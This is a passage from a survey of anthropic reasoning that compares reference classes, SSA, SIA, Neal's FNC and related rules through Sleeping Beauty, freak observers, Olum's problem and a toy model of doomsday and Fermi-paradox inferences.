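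Bostrom answers that you have lost information as well as gained it. In the dark, you knew that you were at an early moment. When the lights come on, that is no longer true, so you no longer know it, and your later opinion need not follow from your earlier one. This shows that relativising the class is consistent with the rules of probability, but it doesn't explain why an hour passing should affect your opinion about a coin that has already landed.

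### How much freedom remains

Bostrom doesn't claim that his equation picks out a single reference class. *Observation Selection Theory* allows any class that is wider than the minimal one and doesn't depend on arbitrary differences. Anyone who rejects the serpent's advice must also choose a class narrower than the universal one. He also considers the rule that you should reason in whichever way you expect to make the largest fraction of its users right. But calculating that fraction requires probabilities that depend on the way of reasoning you are trying to choose. He suspects that some freedom will always remain, and compares choosing a class with choosing prior probabilities, on which reasonable people can also differ.

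Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, rejects this comparison because a prior expresses a belief about the world, whereas a choice of reference class expresses at most an ethical judgement about who counts as one of us. Such a judgement shouldn't affect how long we expect humanity to last. This is a strong objection, since two people could agree on the probability of every physical possibility and still disagree about extinction because one of them includes chimpanzees in the reference class.

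Bostrom can reply that we should rely only on conclusions that hardly depend on the choice of reference class. In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, the final chapter of his book, he argues that an inference is more rigorous if it works for a wider range of classes. The doomsday argument does badly by this standard because it requires us to share a class with people in the distant future, who may have very different beliefs and even different kinds of brain. A version about future people much like us is more persuasive because it needs a weaker assumption. Both versions fail for someone whose class contains only people who don't yet know whether humanity will last.

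The evolutionary argument depends less on the choice of reference class. Evolution's success on Earth is no evidence that intelligence evolves easily, as long as some member of our class would almost certainly exist whether or not it does. A wider class meets this condition with fewer planets, and in an infinite universe any class that contains the minimal one meets it. Carter's inference from the timing of evolution requires slightly more. If our class included only people who believe that their planet is about 4.5 billion years old, we would learn nothing from finding ourselves on such a planet, though that would be an odd class to choose.

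Bostrom doesn't apply his standard to the Great Filter, but we can. In the earlier example, the case for a late filter was weak if we counted only people at our stage and overwhelming if we also counted their descendants. The strong conclusion therefore depends on the choice of reference class, which is also the doomsday argument's weakness.

Comparing classes this way is useful, but it still requires judgement, because we have to decide which classes are reasonable before we can ask whether they agree. One of Bostrom's reasons for avoiding the universal class is that it supports the serpent's reasoning. Someone who accepts that reasoning, as Leslie is willing to do, can keep the universal class and find the doomsday argument rigorous.

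### Conditioning on your exact memories

Neal's own rule, Full Non-indexical Conditioning (FNC), doesn't use a reference class. You use everything you remember as evidence, including details that seem irrelevant, such as the name of your kindergarten teacher. But the evidence is only that someone with those memories exists, not that you are that person.

The details matter because a vague description can mislead. In one of Neal's examples, you take part in an experiment with an unknown number of subjects, and every number from 1 to 20 is equally likely. Each subject tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you use only the fact that somebody got this sequence, the probability of 20 subjects is 6.9 per cent, about seven times that of one subject. But you could just as easily have got any other sequence, so yours shouldn't affect your estimate. The fact that you were recruited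 should affect it, and makes 20 subjects 20 times as probable as one. FNC gives the correct ratio, because the chance that one of the subjects has all your memories is almost exactly proportional to the number of subjects.

The same proportion explains why FNC usually agrees with SIA. Let n be the number of people in your position, and let ε be the tiny chance that any one of them has exactly your memories. Then:

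likelihood under FNC = 1 − (1 − ε)^n

This is nearly n × ε when n × ε is small. The unknown ε is the same for every hypothesis and cancels, so FNC favours hypotheses in proportion to n, as SIA does. It therefore cancels the doomsday shift, suggests that intelligence evolves easily, and supports a late filter. Neal draws a somewhat pessimistic conclusion about our future from the lack of visible aliens, but considers it milder than the doomsday argument's.

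FNC no longer gives the same results as SIA when the universe is so large that your memories probably occur more than once. The table shows this for an invented ε of 10^-40 and two theories, one of which predicts a thousand times as many people in your position as the other.

| People in your position on the smaller theory | Chance that someone has your memories on that theory | Factor in favour of the larger theory |
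|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 10^-20 | 1,000 |
| 10^40 | 63% | 1.6 |
| 10^45 | almost 100% | 1 |

In the last row, FNC no longer favours the theory with more people, but it also stops observations from counting as evidence for one theory over another. Suppose 99 per cent of people who measure some quantity get your result on one theory, while on another only the 1 per cent whose instruments malfunction get it. In a small enough universe, FNC favours the first theory by 99 to 1, as it should. In a very large one, someone with your memories almost certainly gets that result on either theory, so FNC favours neither.

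The minimal class fails in the same way, and the Observation Equation shows why. If your class contains only people with exactly your evidence, the equation divides each world's probability equally among them and then adds the shares back together. The result is the full probability of every world that contains at least one such person, which is also what FNC uses. The two rules are therefore the same if your evidence consists of all your memories. The minimal class gave the wrong answer about the red jackets only because it treated everyone in a red jacket as having the same evidence. If each of them has their own memories, both rules give heads a probability of 1/11, which is correct.

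Neal avoids the problem by considering only universes too small to be likely to contain two people with the same memories, and he discusses infinite ones separately. This is a serious restriction, because the universe may well be infinite. Neal also warns that thought experiments taken to extremes often produce false paradoxes. In the Presumptuous Philosopher, he accepts the philosopher's conclusion if the rival theories differ in how densely observers fill a universe of fixed size, but he thinks we can't draw a clear conclusion if they differ in the size of the universe.

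### Existence and selection

Full Indexical Conditioning (FIC), an alternative that Neal mentioned briefly and that Brewer and colleagues have developed, restores the fact that the memories are yours. For a reasoner called Alice, the likelihood is:

P(Alice exists and is selected) = P(Alice exists) × P(Alice is selected, given that she exists)

The first term is the FNC likelihood, and the second is 1 divided by the number of observers in the class. Brewer and colleagues explain what "selected" means by imagining a professor who writes a computer program to analyse its user's memories. If the universe contains N observers, the professor can't predict which of them will use the program.

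In their main example, Alice is Welsh, has spent her life in a prison cell, and wants to know about the populations of Wales and the United States. Each Welsh person has the same tiny chance ε of being Alice, so:

likelihood = (Welsh population × ε) × 1 ÷ (Welsh population + US population)

Without the constant ε, this is the Welsh share of the combined population. Alice's nationality is evidence that this share is large, but it is not direct evidence about the total. If she at first considers every share from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely, her nationality raises the probability that Wales is the larger country from 1/2 to 3/4.

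Now suppose Alice counts everyone in the United Kingdom and North America. The second term changes, and so does the likelihood. Brewer and colleagues answer that the difference disappears if we write the unknowns as shares instead of population sizes:

Welsh share of everyone = UK share of everyone × Welsh share of the UK

Alice's evidence favours large values of both shares on the right. If she only wants to know what share of the UK is Welsh, the other share doesn't matter, and she can draw the outer boundary of the class wherever she likes. They conclude that the choice of class doesn't affect substantive conclusions if the class is at least as large as the question requires.

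If Alice asks about the UK but includes only herself in the class, the second term is always 1 and FIC becomes FNC. The condition likewise requires someone who asks whether 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live to include all of them in the class. This rules out Bostrom's escape from the doomsday argument, which leaves future people out. Someone who doubts that we are a sample from past and future humans has no reason to accept the condition. Brewer and colleagues support it with intuitive arguments and leave a formal theory of reference classes to later work.

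Even with a large enough class, the claim holds only if the shares are independent. Suppose Alice, who is Welsh, considers two hypotheses equally probable. On the first, Wales and the United States have 50 million people each, and 900 million people live elsewhere. On the second, Wales has 10 million people, the United States has 90 million, and nobody lives elsewhere. She wants to know whether Wales is as populous as the United States. If the class is the people of these two countries, half of it is Welsh on the first hypothesis and a tenth on the second, so she should favour the first by 5 to 1. If the class is everyone, 5 per cent of it is Welsh on the first hypothesis and 10 per cent on the second, so she should favour the second by 2 to 1. Both classes include everyone her question is about, but they support opposite answers.

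The reason is that the population elsewhere depends on which hypothesis is true. Brewer and colleagues give a correction for unknowns linked in this way, but the correction needed here comes from counting everyone. Someone who uses the smaller class has no reason to apply it unless she already accepts the larger one. Such links are common in the arguments about our future, where a hypothesis about people like us often implies something about how many other observers there will be.

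FIC also keeps the doomsday factor of 1/N, which Brewer and colleagues apply both to our species and to the whole genus *Homo*. If the genus has H members and our species makes up a share f of them, our species has f × H members. Selecting Alice from our species gives a likelihood of 1 ÷ (f × H), while selecting her from the genus gives 1 ÷ H. If f is known, the two likelihoods differ only by a constant factor, and Alice reaches the same conclusion about H. If f is unknown, the choice can matter. Suppose other species of *Homo* will greatly outnumber us only if they outlive us. Their numbers then count against the hypothesis that we have successors only if Alice is selected from the whole genus.

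FIC supports much weaker conclusions than FNC about how easily observers arise. Let θ be the chance that life begins on a suitable planet, and φ the chance that it then leads to conscious observers. Brewer and colleagues begin by giving each tenfold range of θ and φ the same probability. Under FNC, Alice's existence alone then makes her 99.9 per cent sure that life begins on more than one suitable planet in a thousand. Under FIC, the likelihood is proportional to the chance that at least one observer exists anywhere. With a million suitable planets, Alice's existence is evidence only against values of θ × φ well below one in a million. Under FIC, then, our existence doesn't support premise 2 of the evolutionary argument for AI.

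Brewer and colleagues don't discuss the Great Filter, but under their condition, FIC, someone who asks whether civilisations expand has to include the members of expanding civilisations in the reference class. FIC therefore favours a late filter as strongly as SSA does when the class includes all people.

FIC and SSA are closely related. If n people are in Alice's position and the class has r members, the FIC likelihood is n × ε ÷ r, which is the SSA likelihood multiplied by a constant. Brewer and colleagues say that anyone who accepts FIC also accepts SSA. The existence term mainly makes explicit that a hypothesis loses support if it implies there would probably be no observers.

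The selection term is open to dispute. If the professor's program runs only once, each of N people has one chance in N of being its user. But if every observer runs their own copy, more observers means more runs, and nobody is selected. Our situation seems more like the second case, because everyone reasons from their own memories. Selection also has an odd consequence. Brewer and colleagues acknowledge that your being human is weak evidence that humans make up a large share of conscious beings, and that this reasoning best supports solipsism, the hypothesis that you are the only conscious being.

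Part of the disagreement is also about the priors. FIC includes no preference for large populations, but its formula allows a prior proportional to the number of people in the class. Such a prior would cancel the selection term and give the results of SIA. Brewer and colleagues would consider it unjustified, while a supporter of SIA would say our existence requires it.

### The case for SIA

Carlsmith argues for SIA partly because it extends ordinary reasoning to cases where we don't know who we are. In one example, God tosses two coins. If the first lands heads, he creates one person, and the second coin decides whether it is Alice or Bob. If the first lands tails, he creates both. You find that you are Bob. Bob exists in three of the four equally likely outcomes, and the first coin landed heads in only one of them, so the natural answer is 1/3, which is also what SIA gives. SSA gives 1/2,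 because it halves the weight of the two tails outcomes, where you might have been Alice instead.

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a better-known example. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and wakes on Monday. If a coin lands tails, she also wakes on Tuesday, with her memory of Monday erased. According to *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, the probability she should give to heads when she wakes depends on her reference class. If the class contains only awakenings at which she doesn't know the day, the probability is 1/2. If the class also includes her moments before the experiment and after she learns that it is Monday, and nobody else exists, the probability is 2/5. If the class includes a very large number of other observers, the probability approaches 1/3. Under SIA, it is 1/3 in every case.

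A simple argument supports 1/3. Suppose Beauty wakes on both days whichever way the coin lands. When she wakes, heads on Monday, heads on Tuesday, tails on Monday and tails on Tuesday each have a probability of 1/4. If she then learns that it is not heads on Tuesday, the other three possibilities are still equally likely, so heads has a probability of 1/3. In the original problem, she has the same three possibilities and no other relevant information. Neal considers the case for 1/3 conclusive. Critics object that Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once, so waking tells her nothing new. Supporters of SIA reply that she did not know on Sunday that this particular awakening would happen.

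This argument also leads to the Presumptuous Philosopher problem. If Beauty wakes a trillion times on tails, the same reasoning makes her a trillion to one confident that a fair coin landed tails. Carlsmith therefore doubts that any theory can give the attractive answer about two awakenings without the unattractive one about theories of the cosmos. He compares this to a problem in population ethics. If we measure how good a population is by adding up everyone's wellbeing, a large enough number of barely worthwhile lives is better than a smaller number of excellent ones. Many philosophers find this repugnant, but the theories that avoid it have serious problems too. He suggests that accepting the unpleasant conclusion might be the better choice in both cases, but hopes that someone will find a better theory.

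Adelstein argues further for SIA in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*. He is right that SSA with a wide class leads to conclusions like the serpent's. A relativised class avoids them, but anyone who uses one will have opinions that a bookmaker can exploit. SIA avoids both problems without anyone having to decide whether the class includes chimpanzees.

### Large numbers and infinite populations

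SIA's advantages depend on counting the people who could be you, and the counting can go wrong. Suppose a stranger claims that 10^100 people with exactly your experiences live in a hidden realm. Unless you initially give this claim a probability below about one in 10^100, you have to take it seriously under SIA, and the stranger can always name a larger number. Carlsmith points out that moral theories have a similar problem when someone promises to save an absurdly large number of lives, and that we don't stop trying to save lives because of it. This is a fair reason not to reject SIA immediately, but we still don't know how to judge the stranger's claim.

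It can also be unclear how many observers there are. Suppose a computer runs a conscious mind, and someone splits each of its circuits lengthwise into two that each carry out the same computation as the original. There may now be two minds or still one. Applying SIA requires an answer, although applying SSA often does too.

Infinite populations are a more serious problem. Once SIA has made you certain that infinitely many people are in your position, it is hard to use it to compare the infinite worlds that remain. Suppose God has a button that creates infinitely many copies of you, and he presses it once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Both outcomes produce infinitely many copies, and neither infinity is larger in the usual sense. SIA therefore seems to give no reason to prefer tails, although it would favour tails by 2 to 1 if each press created only a trillion copies.

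Rejecting SIA doesn't remove the difficulty. The Observation Equation divides by the number of class members in a world, so it also breaks down when that number is infinite. And if you know you belong to a finite group, such as the first 200 billion humans, SSA makes you certain that the rest of your class is not infinite, because your group would be an infinitely small share of it. This is as presumptuous as SIA's certainty in the other direction. But SIA's two problems are worse together, because it makes you certain that you live in an infinite world, where it can't be used to work out what to expect.

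The usual remedy for infinite worlds is to compare densities of observers instead of totals. Bostrom suggests counting only the observer-moments within some distance of you, then taking the limit of the probability as that distance grows. This works if all regions of space are much alike, but it changes SIA. Two infinite worlds in which people like you are equally common now get equal weight, so you no longer favour a world just for being larger, though you still favour one in which people like you are more densely packed.

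In some infinite worlds there is no density to calculate. In one of Bostrom's examples, a single observer lives forever. He sees one thing for a day, a second thing for two days, the first again for four days, the second for eight, and so on. The fraction of his life spent seeing the first thing keeps swinging between one-third and two-thirds. If you knew that you were this observer but not how old you were, you could not use any of these rules to work out what you should expect to see.

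## Which consequences of a reference class can be tested

Argument alone hasn't settled which reference class to use, and observation can test a class only in combination with a theory about which observers exist. Suppose the class is all intelligent beings in the Solar System. If such beings fill Jupiter's atmosphere, nearly all members of the class are Jovians, and it is surprising that we are human. If Jupiter is empty, every member is human, and our being human is unsurprising. Our being human therefore counts against the combination of this class with the theory that Jupiter is inhabited, and we could reject either one.

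In *Are We Typical?*, the physicists Hartle and Srednicki (2007) think it is absurd to conclude that Jupiter is empty just because we are human. They call this mistake the selection fallacy, which is to calculate as though we had been randomly selected from a class when we have no evidence that we were. If noticing that you are human were like a random draw, the paper's two human authors would count as two draws, and would be much stronger evidence against the existence of Jovians than one. A defender of SSA can agree that we were not randomly drawn, since SSA is only a rule to reason as if we had been. She can add that two colleagues on Earth will always belong to the same species, so the second adds no evidence.

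Simpson argues that anyone can find evidence of being typical in a few minutes by comparing their own blood type, hair colour and country of birth with figures for the world's population. He then extends the result from countries to human colonies on other planets, and from colonies to civilisations that evolved independently. But the check works only because we know how common these traits are. We have no such figures for aliens or future people, so the check can't show that we are typical of them.

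### Testing a theory and a class together

Hartle and Srednicki at first wanted to compare theories by the probability that someone, somewhere, has our data. FNC uses the same method and has the same weakness in a very large universe. Bousso, Freivogel and Yang object in *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007) that this method would end experimental science. Suppose a theory gives an experimental result a one in 1,000 chance, and 10,000 laboratories across the universe run the experiment. The chance that at least one of them gets the result is 99.995 per cent, so if we got it, that would be almost no evidence against the theory. We would have to know how many laboratories exist before we could reject any theory.

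*Typicality Defended* (2007) traces the disagreement to how a theory defines its likelihoods, and proposes that the likelihoods of all possible sets of data should add up to 1. Hartle and Srednicki's likelihoods don't add up to 1. In a large universe with both red and blue regions, the probability that someone sees red and the probability that someone sees blue are each almost 1, so they add up to almost 2.

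Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, accept that a theory of the universe needs a supplement, and they add a "xerographic distribution", which gives the probability that we are each of the observers we might be. Equal probabilities for everyone in some class amount to SSA with that class, but the probabilities can also be unequal. Observations then test the theory and the distribution together, as a pair they call a framework. They treat beliefs about physics and beliefs about our place in the universe as independent, so the prior for a framework is the theory's prior multiplied by the distribution's. As *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology* (2017) notes, this also lets one compare several distributions while keeping the theory fixed.

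Azhar (2015), in *Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology*, works through a small example. A universe passes through three cycles, each either red or blue throughout. Whatever its colour, each cycle has a probability p of containing observers, who see the colour correctly. We see red. Let R be the number of red cycles according to some theory. The likelihood of our seeing red depends on the class:

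all observers: (R ÷ 3) × (1 − (1 − p)^3)

only observers who see red: 1 − (1 − p)^R

The first formula multiplies the chance that anyone exists by the share of cycles that are red. The second is the chance that at least one red cycle has observers.

| Red cycles | Class | Likelihood if p = 0.5 | Likelihood if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | All observers | 29% | 33% |
| One | Only those who see red | 50% | 90% |
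| Two | All observers | 58% | 67% |
| Two | Only those who see red | 75% | 99% |
| Three | Either | 87.5% | 99.9% |

Two red cycles with the wide class do better than one red cycle with the narrow class if p is 0.5, but worse if p is 0.9. The order changes at about 0.63. Azhar concludes that we shouldn't assume in advance that we are typical of the people who share our data, but should find the most probable framework and infer from it how typical we are.

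For any one theory, however, the narrow class never does worse than the wide one. Srednicki and Hartle call this trivial, because if a class contains only people who see red, the prediction that its members see red can't fail. Someone using such a class could also learn nothing from the red jackets in Carlsmith's example. If we judged classes by how well they explain data we already have, we would therefore choose whichever class predicts least. It is fairer to fix the class first and then test it on new data, and Srednicki and Hartle do favour frameworks that successfully predict new observations.

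New data may still not settle the matter. *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (Azhar 2016) gives an example involving dark matter, the unseen material that outweighs ordinary matter by about five to one and may consist of several kinds of particle. Suppose a theory implies that the mixture varies between regions of the universe. In some simple models, a typical region has one dominant kind, while an untypical one can have several. If we consider only regions with the total amount of dark matter that we observe, typical regions can instead have several important kinds, while some untypical ones have only one. Finding a single dominant kind would then support both the view that we are typical of all regions and the view that we are untypical of regions with our total amount of dark matter.

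It is also not entirely clear what we would be testing. The two classes in the three-cycle example describe the same universe, so it is hard to say what would make one of them true. Neal's complaint that a class isn't a belief about the world applies here too. We can still ask which class has led to successful predictions, but then we are judging a method of reasoning rather than discovering something about the universe.

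### Why we don't belong to a huge civilisation

Olum, in *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation*, derives a prediction that seems to have failed already. He counts only observers who are alive now, so excluding people who haven't been born doesn't avoid the problem. An infinite universe contains civilisations billions of years older than ours, and some of them have presumably filled their galaxies. If a galaxy has a billion suitable planets with 10 billion inhabitants each, its civilisation has 10^19 members. Olum cautiously assumes that 90 per cent of existing civilisations are as small as ours. Even so, only about one observer in 100 million belongs to a small civilisation, as we do. He thinks the true share is one in a billion or less, because some civilisations may have filled many galaxies or learned to use far more of their stars' energy.

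The cosmologist Alexander Vilenkin's principle of mediocrity treats us as a typical civilisation instead of typical individuals, which makes our civilisation's small size unsurprising. Olum objects with a thought experiment in which you know that thousands of people, including you, are being sorted into equal numbers of groups of 10 and groups of 1,000. You should expect to be in a large group, and discussing the question with the rest of your group doesn't change that.

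Another response is to exclude members of large civilisations from the reference class, perhaps because they learned their civilisation's size long ago and no longer wonder about it. Olum objects that the same reasoning would undermine an ordinary inference in physics. When he wrote, physicists hadn't yet found the Higgs particle, but they had ruled out low masses for it because their accelerators should have produced a Higgs that light. If the mass were low, most civilisations with such accelerators would have found the particle and stopped wondering about its mass. Excluding them would leave only civilisations that had failed to find it, so our own failure would no longer be evidence against a low mass. Anyone who excludes large civilisations therefore has to explain why the same exclusion would be wrong in physics.

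Olum would rather change the theory of how civilisations develop, though he doesn't find this easy either. It would require that fewer than about one in a billion civilisations become large. He suggests this might happen if civilisations faced nine obstacles and only a tenth got past each. Possible obstacles include nuclear war, dangerous technology, the loss of separate individuals and a lack of interest in colonising space. *Too Early?* responds to what it calls "Olum's problem" by linking the history of civilisations to the evolution of the Galaxy. If conditions in young galaxies kept civilisations from appearing much earlier than ours, few would have had time to grow. *Defining civilization utilizing anthropic reasoning* keeps the sampling assumption and concludes that part of our theoretical understanding of the universe must be wrong.

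Srednicki and Hartle's method shows why the failed prediction doesn't establish whether the assumption about civilisations or the choice of reference class is wrong. Suppose that either a tenth of civilisations are large or none are, and that the right reference class is either all observers or only people in small civilisations. The table uses Olum's figure of one in 100 million and two invented sets of priors.

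| Prior for the wide class | Prior for large civilisations existing | Wide class afterwards | Large civilisations afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 1% | 98% |
| 99% | 50% | 98% | 1% |

You give up whichever belief you held more weakly. We have never observed a large civilisation, so the assumption that they are common is a guess and easy to give up. But the narrow class gains support here only because it could not have failed this test, as in the three-cycle example. Our civilisation's small size is good evidence against combining a wide class with the assumption that large civilisations are common, but much weaker evidence against the wide class itself.

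### Freak observers

A freak observer is a brain, or something that works like one, that forms by chance out of heat or empty space, with false memories. Physicists usually call it a Boltzmann brain. The chance of one forming in any particular place is extremely small, but if the universe goes on expanding forever after its stars have died, there is unlimited time for it to happen. In a model that Srednicki and Hartle discuss, infinitely many form, and the tiny fraction with exactly our memories still vastly outnumber the ordinary observers with the same memories.

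If we are typical, then, we are almost certainly freak observers, and what we see next should be disordered and unrelated to what we remember, but it is orderly and fits our memories. Narrowing the class to observers with exactly our experiences, which blocked the doomsday argument, doesn't avoid this false prediction, because nearly all of those observers are freak observers too. We have to give up either the cosmology or the assumption that we are equally likely to be any observer in the class.

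According to Hartle and Srednicki, the physicist Don Page rejects the cosmology, arguing that the universe must be limited in time and space because otherwise there would be too many freak observers. Srednicki and Hartle keep the cosmology but drop the assumption that we have an equal chance of being any of the observers. They assign a probability close to zero to our being far from a Big Bang, which makes it likely that we are ordinary observers with a real past. The resulting framework predicts an orderly future, and they count each time this prediction comes true as support for the assumption that we are untypical. In *The Observer Strikes Back* (2015), Hartle and the physicist Thomas Hertog likewise say that Boltzmann brains are no problem if we assume that we are not typical of deluded observers.

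Bostrom's theory leads to Page's answer for a cosmology in which most observers are freak observers. In *Observation Selection Theory Applied* he recommends a reference class slightly wider than the minimal one, one that also includes people whose experiences differ a little from ours. Freak observers form at random, so hardly any of them have orderly evidence like ours. A theory on which most observers are freaks therefore makes our evidence extremely improbable. Bostrom expects ordinary observers to vastly outnumber freaks, in which case we can ignore the freaks, but he sets infinite universes aside.

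Srednicki and Hartle's solution has the drawback that it would protect any cosmology, however many freak observers it implied. They accept that we should treat our laboratory as typical of all those running the same experiment, since nothing distinguishes them. They treat freak observers differently because freak observers live in different physical conditions, which is true but doesn't show that we are unlikely to be among them.

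There is another reason not to accept both the cosmology and equal chances. Someone who concluded from physics that he was a freak observer would have to regard his memories of learning physics as false, and so would lose his reason for the conclusion. This doesn't show which assumption is wrong, but the cosmology seems the better one to doubt, because equal chances have served well in ordinary science, while theories about the universe's unlimited future are still speculative.

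### Lacki's charge of solipsism

In *The Noonday Argument*, Lacki (2021) argues that the sampling rule itself is at fault. He begins with a parody of Gott's interval. About 109 billion people have been born so far. If we are typical, there is a 5 per cent chance that we are in the middle 5 per cent of all births, so we can be 95 per cent confident that the number of people still to be born is not between 98 and 119 billion. This "Noonday Argument" is as valid as Gott's, but it allows a future with no births or with infinitely many.

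The parody doesn't undermine Leslie's version of the doomsday argument, which Lacki uses to find out why the argument favours small totals. Suppose you knew only how far you were from the middle of human history, counted in births. If there were N births in total, your likelihood of having any particular position would still be 1/N, so a small total would still be favoured. The order of births therefore doesn't contribute to the penalty on large totals. SSA with a wide class penalises every theory in proportion to its number of distinguishable observers (those whose experiences differ), wherever and whenever they live.

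Taken to its extreme, the penalty favours solipsism. Brewer and colleagues accept this as a weak effect of their own rule, but under SSA the effect can be strong. The likelihood of being you is 1 if you are the only observer, but one in 109 billion if all 109 billion people were conscious. Someone who initially gave solipsism a one-in-a-million chance should therefore end up favouring it by about 100,000 to 1. A much lower starting probability could avoid this, but no probability above zero is low enough if the universe contains infinitely many distinguishable observers. Lacki considers the conclusion unacceptable and rejects the reasoning that leads to it.

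He also argues that anyone certain of the wide class would dismiss the evidence that could refute it. Suppose astronomers announced the discovery of a society spanning a galaxy. If its existence would make our own position 10^20 times less likely, and the chance that the data were faked was one in a billion, a user of the wide class should favour fraud by about 100 billion to 1. A person who gave some credence to other classes could still learn from the discovery, which is a good reason to follow Srednicki and Hartle in never giving any class a probability of 1.

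Lacki proposes Fine Graining with Auxiliary Indexicals (FGAI) rather than adopting SIA, because SIA gives a galactic future a prior probability something like 10^20 times that of early extinction, and nobody actually reasons that way. FGAI replaces a general theory with detailed hypotheses about what happens physically at each place. For example, a theory on which 99 per cent of laboratories get some result covers many ways of distributing the results, and any particular laboratory gets that result in 99 per cent of them. We can then learn from an experiment without treating ourselves as a random draw.

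In FGAI, facts about who and where you are set the weights you give to judgements made from each place you might be. These weights act as a kind of reference class, but the facts themselves don't directly support or count against a physical theory. The doomsday argument therefore fails when you apply it to yourself, though it can still work for an outsider who examines a human chosen at random. FGAI still requires a choice of class, but it limits how that choice can affect our beliefs about physics.

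### Tests still to come

Four astronomical searches could provide new evidence. Each tests a class or a sampling rule only in combination with other assumptions.

| Search | What a positive result would favour | What a negative result would favour |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced life near red dwarfs | A deadline such as Hanson's, or a class that leaves out the distant future | A wide class, with no need for a deadline |
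| A second origin of life in the Solar System | An easy start to life, as SIA leads us to expect | A hard start, but only slightly |
| Expanding civilisations | SIA, or a class without their members | Rare or slow-to-appear expansion, under any rule |
| Inhabited planets mostly smaller than the Earth | Sampling by person | Sampling by civilisation |

Lacki puts the factors from arguments about red dwarfs at only roughly 10 to 100, compared with more than 10^40 for some versions of the doomsday argument. But detecting microbes near a red dwarf would do little to settle why we orbit a different kind of star, because that puzzle concerns observers. James Webb Space Telescope observations of TRAPPIST-1 e, a rocky planet orbiting a red dwarf, were published in September 2025 and left it unclear whether the planet even has an atmosphere.

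NASA announced in September 2025 that its Perseverance rover had found possible traces of ancient microbes in a Martian rock. The test requires life that began separately from life on Earth, so confirming the traces would not be enough, because meteorites can carry material between the two planets. Even if a separate origin were established, it would favour SIA by only about 2 to 1 if the chance that life starts easily were 50 per cent under SSA and nearly 100 per cent under SIA. It would be much stronger evidence against the view that the Great Filter lies at the origin of life.

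Searches, including the survey of 100,000 galaxies that Sandberg and colleagues used, have found no clear case of an expanding civilisation. Finding one would be strong evidence against holding both that the universal class is correct and that we live outside such a civilisation. Continued failure to find one is harder to interpret, because we would also see nothing if civilisations expanded almost as fast as light.

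The prediction about planet size comes from Simpson (2015), in *The Nature of Inhabited Planets and their Inhabitants*. Over 98 per cent of people live in a country more populous than the median, and he argues that the same bias applies to planets. Suppose half of all inhabited planets have three times the radius of the others, with the same number of people per square kilometre. The large planets have nine times the area, so nine in ten people live on a large planet. A typical person's planet is therefore larger than a typical inhabited planet.

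Simpson assumes that planets' radii follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and that larger planets have proportionally larger populations. He concludes with 95 per cent confidence that a randomly chosen inhabited planet has less than 1.2 times the Earth's radius. The limit falls to 0.9 if the sizes of inhabited planets vary widely, and rises to 1.4 if planets less than half as wide as the Earth can't support life. By similar reasoning, most intelligent species should weigh more than 300 kilograms, since smaller animals usually have larger populations.

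According to Simpson, this prediction follows from both SSA and SIA, but it doesn't follow if we treat ourselves as a typical civilisation, as Vilenkin does. A good sample of inhabited planets could therefore help decide whether we should count individuals or civilisations. The analysis would have to allow for signs of life possibly being easier to detect on large planets. If the prediction failed, that might only show that population doesn't grow with a planet's area.

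Nobody has yet confirmed life on any planet except the Earth, so the test hasn't begun. In April 2025, astronomers led by Nikku Madhusudhan at Cambridge reported a possible sign of life on K2-18 b, which orbits a red dwarf and is about 2.6 times as wide as the Earth. Others dispute the signal. If it proved to be life, the planet's large size would count somewhat against Simpson's prediction.

### How much each inference demands

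Until we have such evidence, we can use Bostrom's criterion of rigour and prefer conclusions that hold for many classes. He informally ranks the solution to the freak-observer problem highest, which works for any class slightly wider than the minimal one, and the doomsday argument lowest. If we add the arguments from the empty sky and from our early date, the criterion suggests the following order for the five inferences.

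| Inference, from least to most demanding | What the class has to be like |
|---|---|
| Our own evolution doesn't show that intelligence evolves easily | It would almost certainly have members either way, and it leaves out animals |
| The time we took to evolve is evidence of hard steps | It also includes observers who took much longer or shorter to evolve |
| The empty sky makes a late filter much more likely | It includes the members of civilisations that expand |
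| Our birth rank makes early extinction more likely | It includes our distant descendants, however different they are |
| Our early date shows that expanding civilisations set a deadline | It includes people who evolve a trillion years from now but leaves out colonists |

The order assumes SSA, since someone who accepts SIA rejects the first inference whatever reference class they use. The arguments from the empty sky and from birth rank are close together in the order, and both have weaker versions that require less.

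An inference that requires few assumptions about the reference class can still be weak for other reasons. Carter's estimate of the number of hard steps is one example, which Bostrom considers shaky because of its biological assumptions. The argument from our early date comes last because the reference class it needs is so hard to justify.

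## The risk estimates compared in one model

The doomsday argument, the evolutionary argument and the argument from Fermi's paradox have each been made with different numbers, so their results are hard to compare. A toy model lets us calculate all three results from the same assumptions. Its inputs are invented, so it illustrates how the rules and reference classes differ but doesn't estimate our actual prospects.

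### Four possible worlds

Suppose a region of space produces one civilisation at our stage if intelligence is hard to evolve, and 1,000 if it isn't. These numbers stand in for Hard and Non-hard Intelligence, though the original hypotheses differ by far more than a factor of 1,000. Each civilisation later expands with probability 0.9 if the world is safe, or 0.0001 if it is doomed. All four combinations are equally likely beforehand. A civilisation has one unit of observers before it expands and another million units if it expands. We would see any other civilisation that had expanded, and we see none.

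"Survival" in this model means that our own civilisation expands. Its prior probability is the average of 0.9 and 0.0001, or 45 per cent.

The empty sky practically eliminates a safe world with 1,000 civilisations, because the chance that none of the other 999 expands is 0.1^999. In a doomed world with 1,000 civilisations, that chance is 0.9999^999, or about 0.905. If we are the only civilisation, the sky is certain to look empty.

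The table shows the weight each combination gets. Under SSA, the weight is the average share of the reference class that is in our position. Under SIA, it is the average number of units of people in our position.

| Combination | SSA, observers before expansion | SSA, all observers | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, safe | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Hard, doomed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Non-hard, safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-hard, doomed | 0.905 | 0.905 | 905 |
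| Total | 2.905 | 2.005 | 907 |

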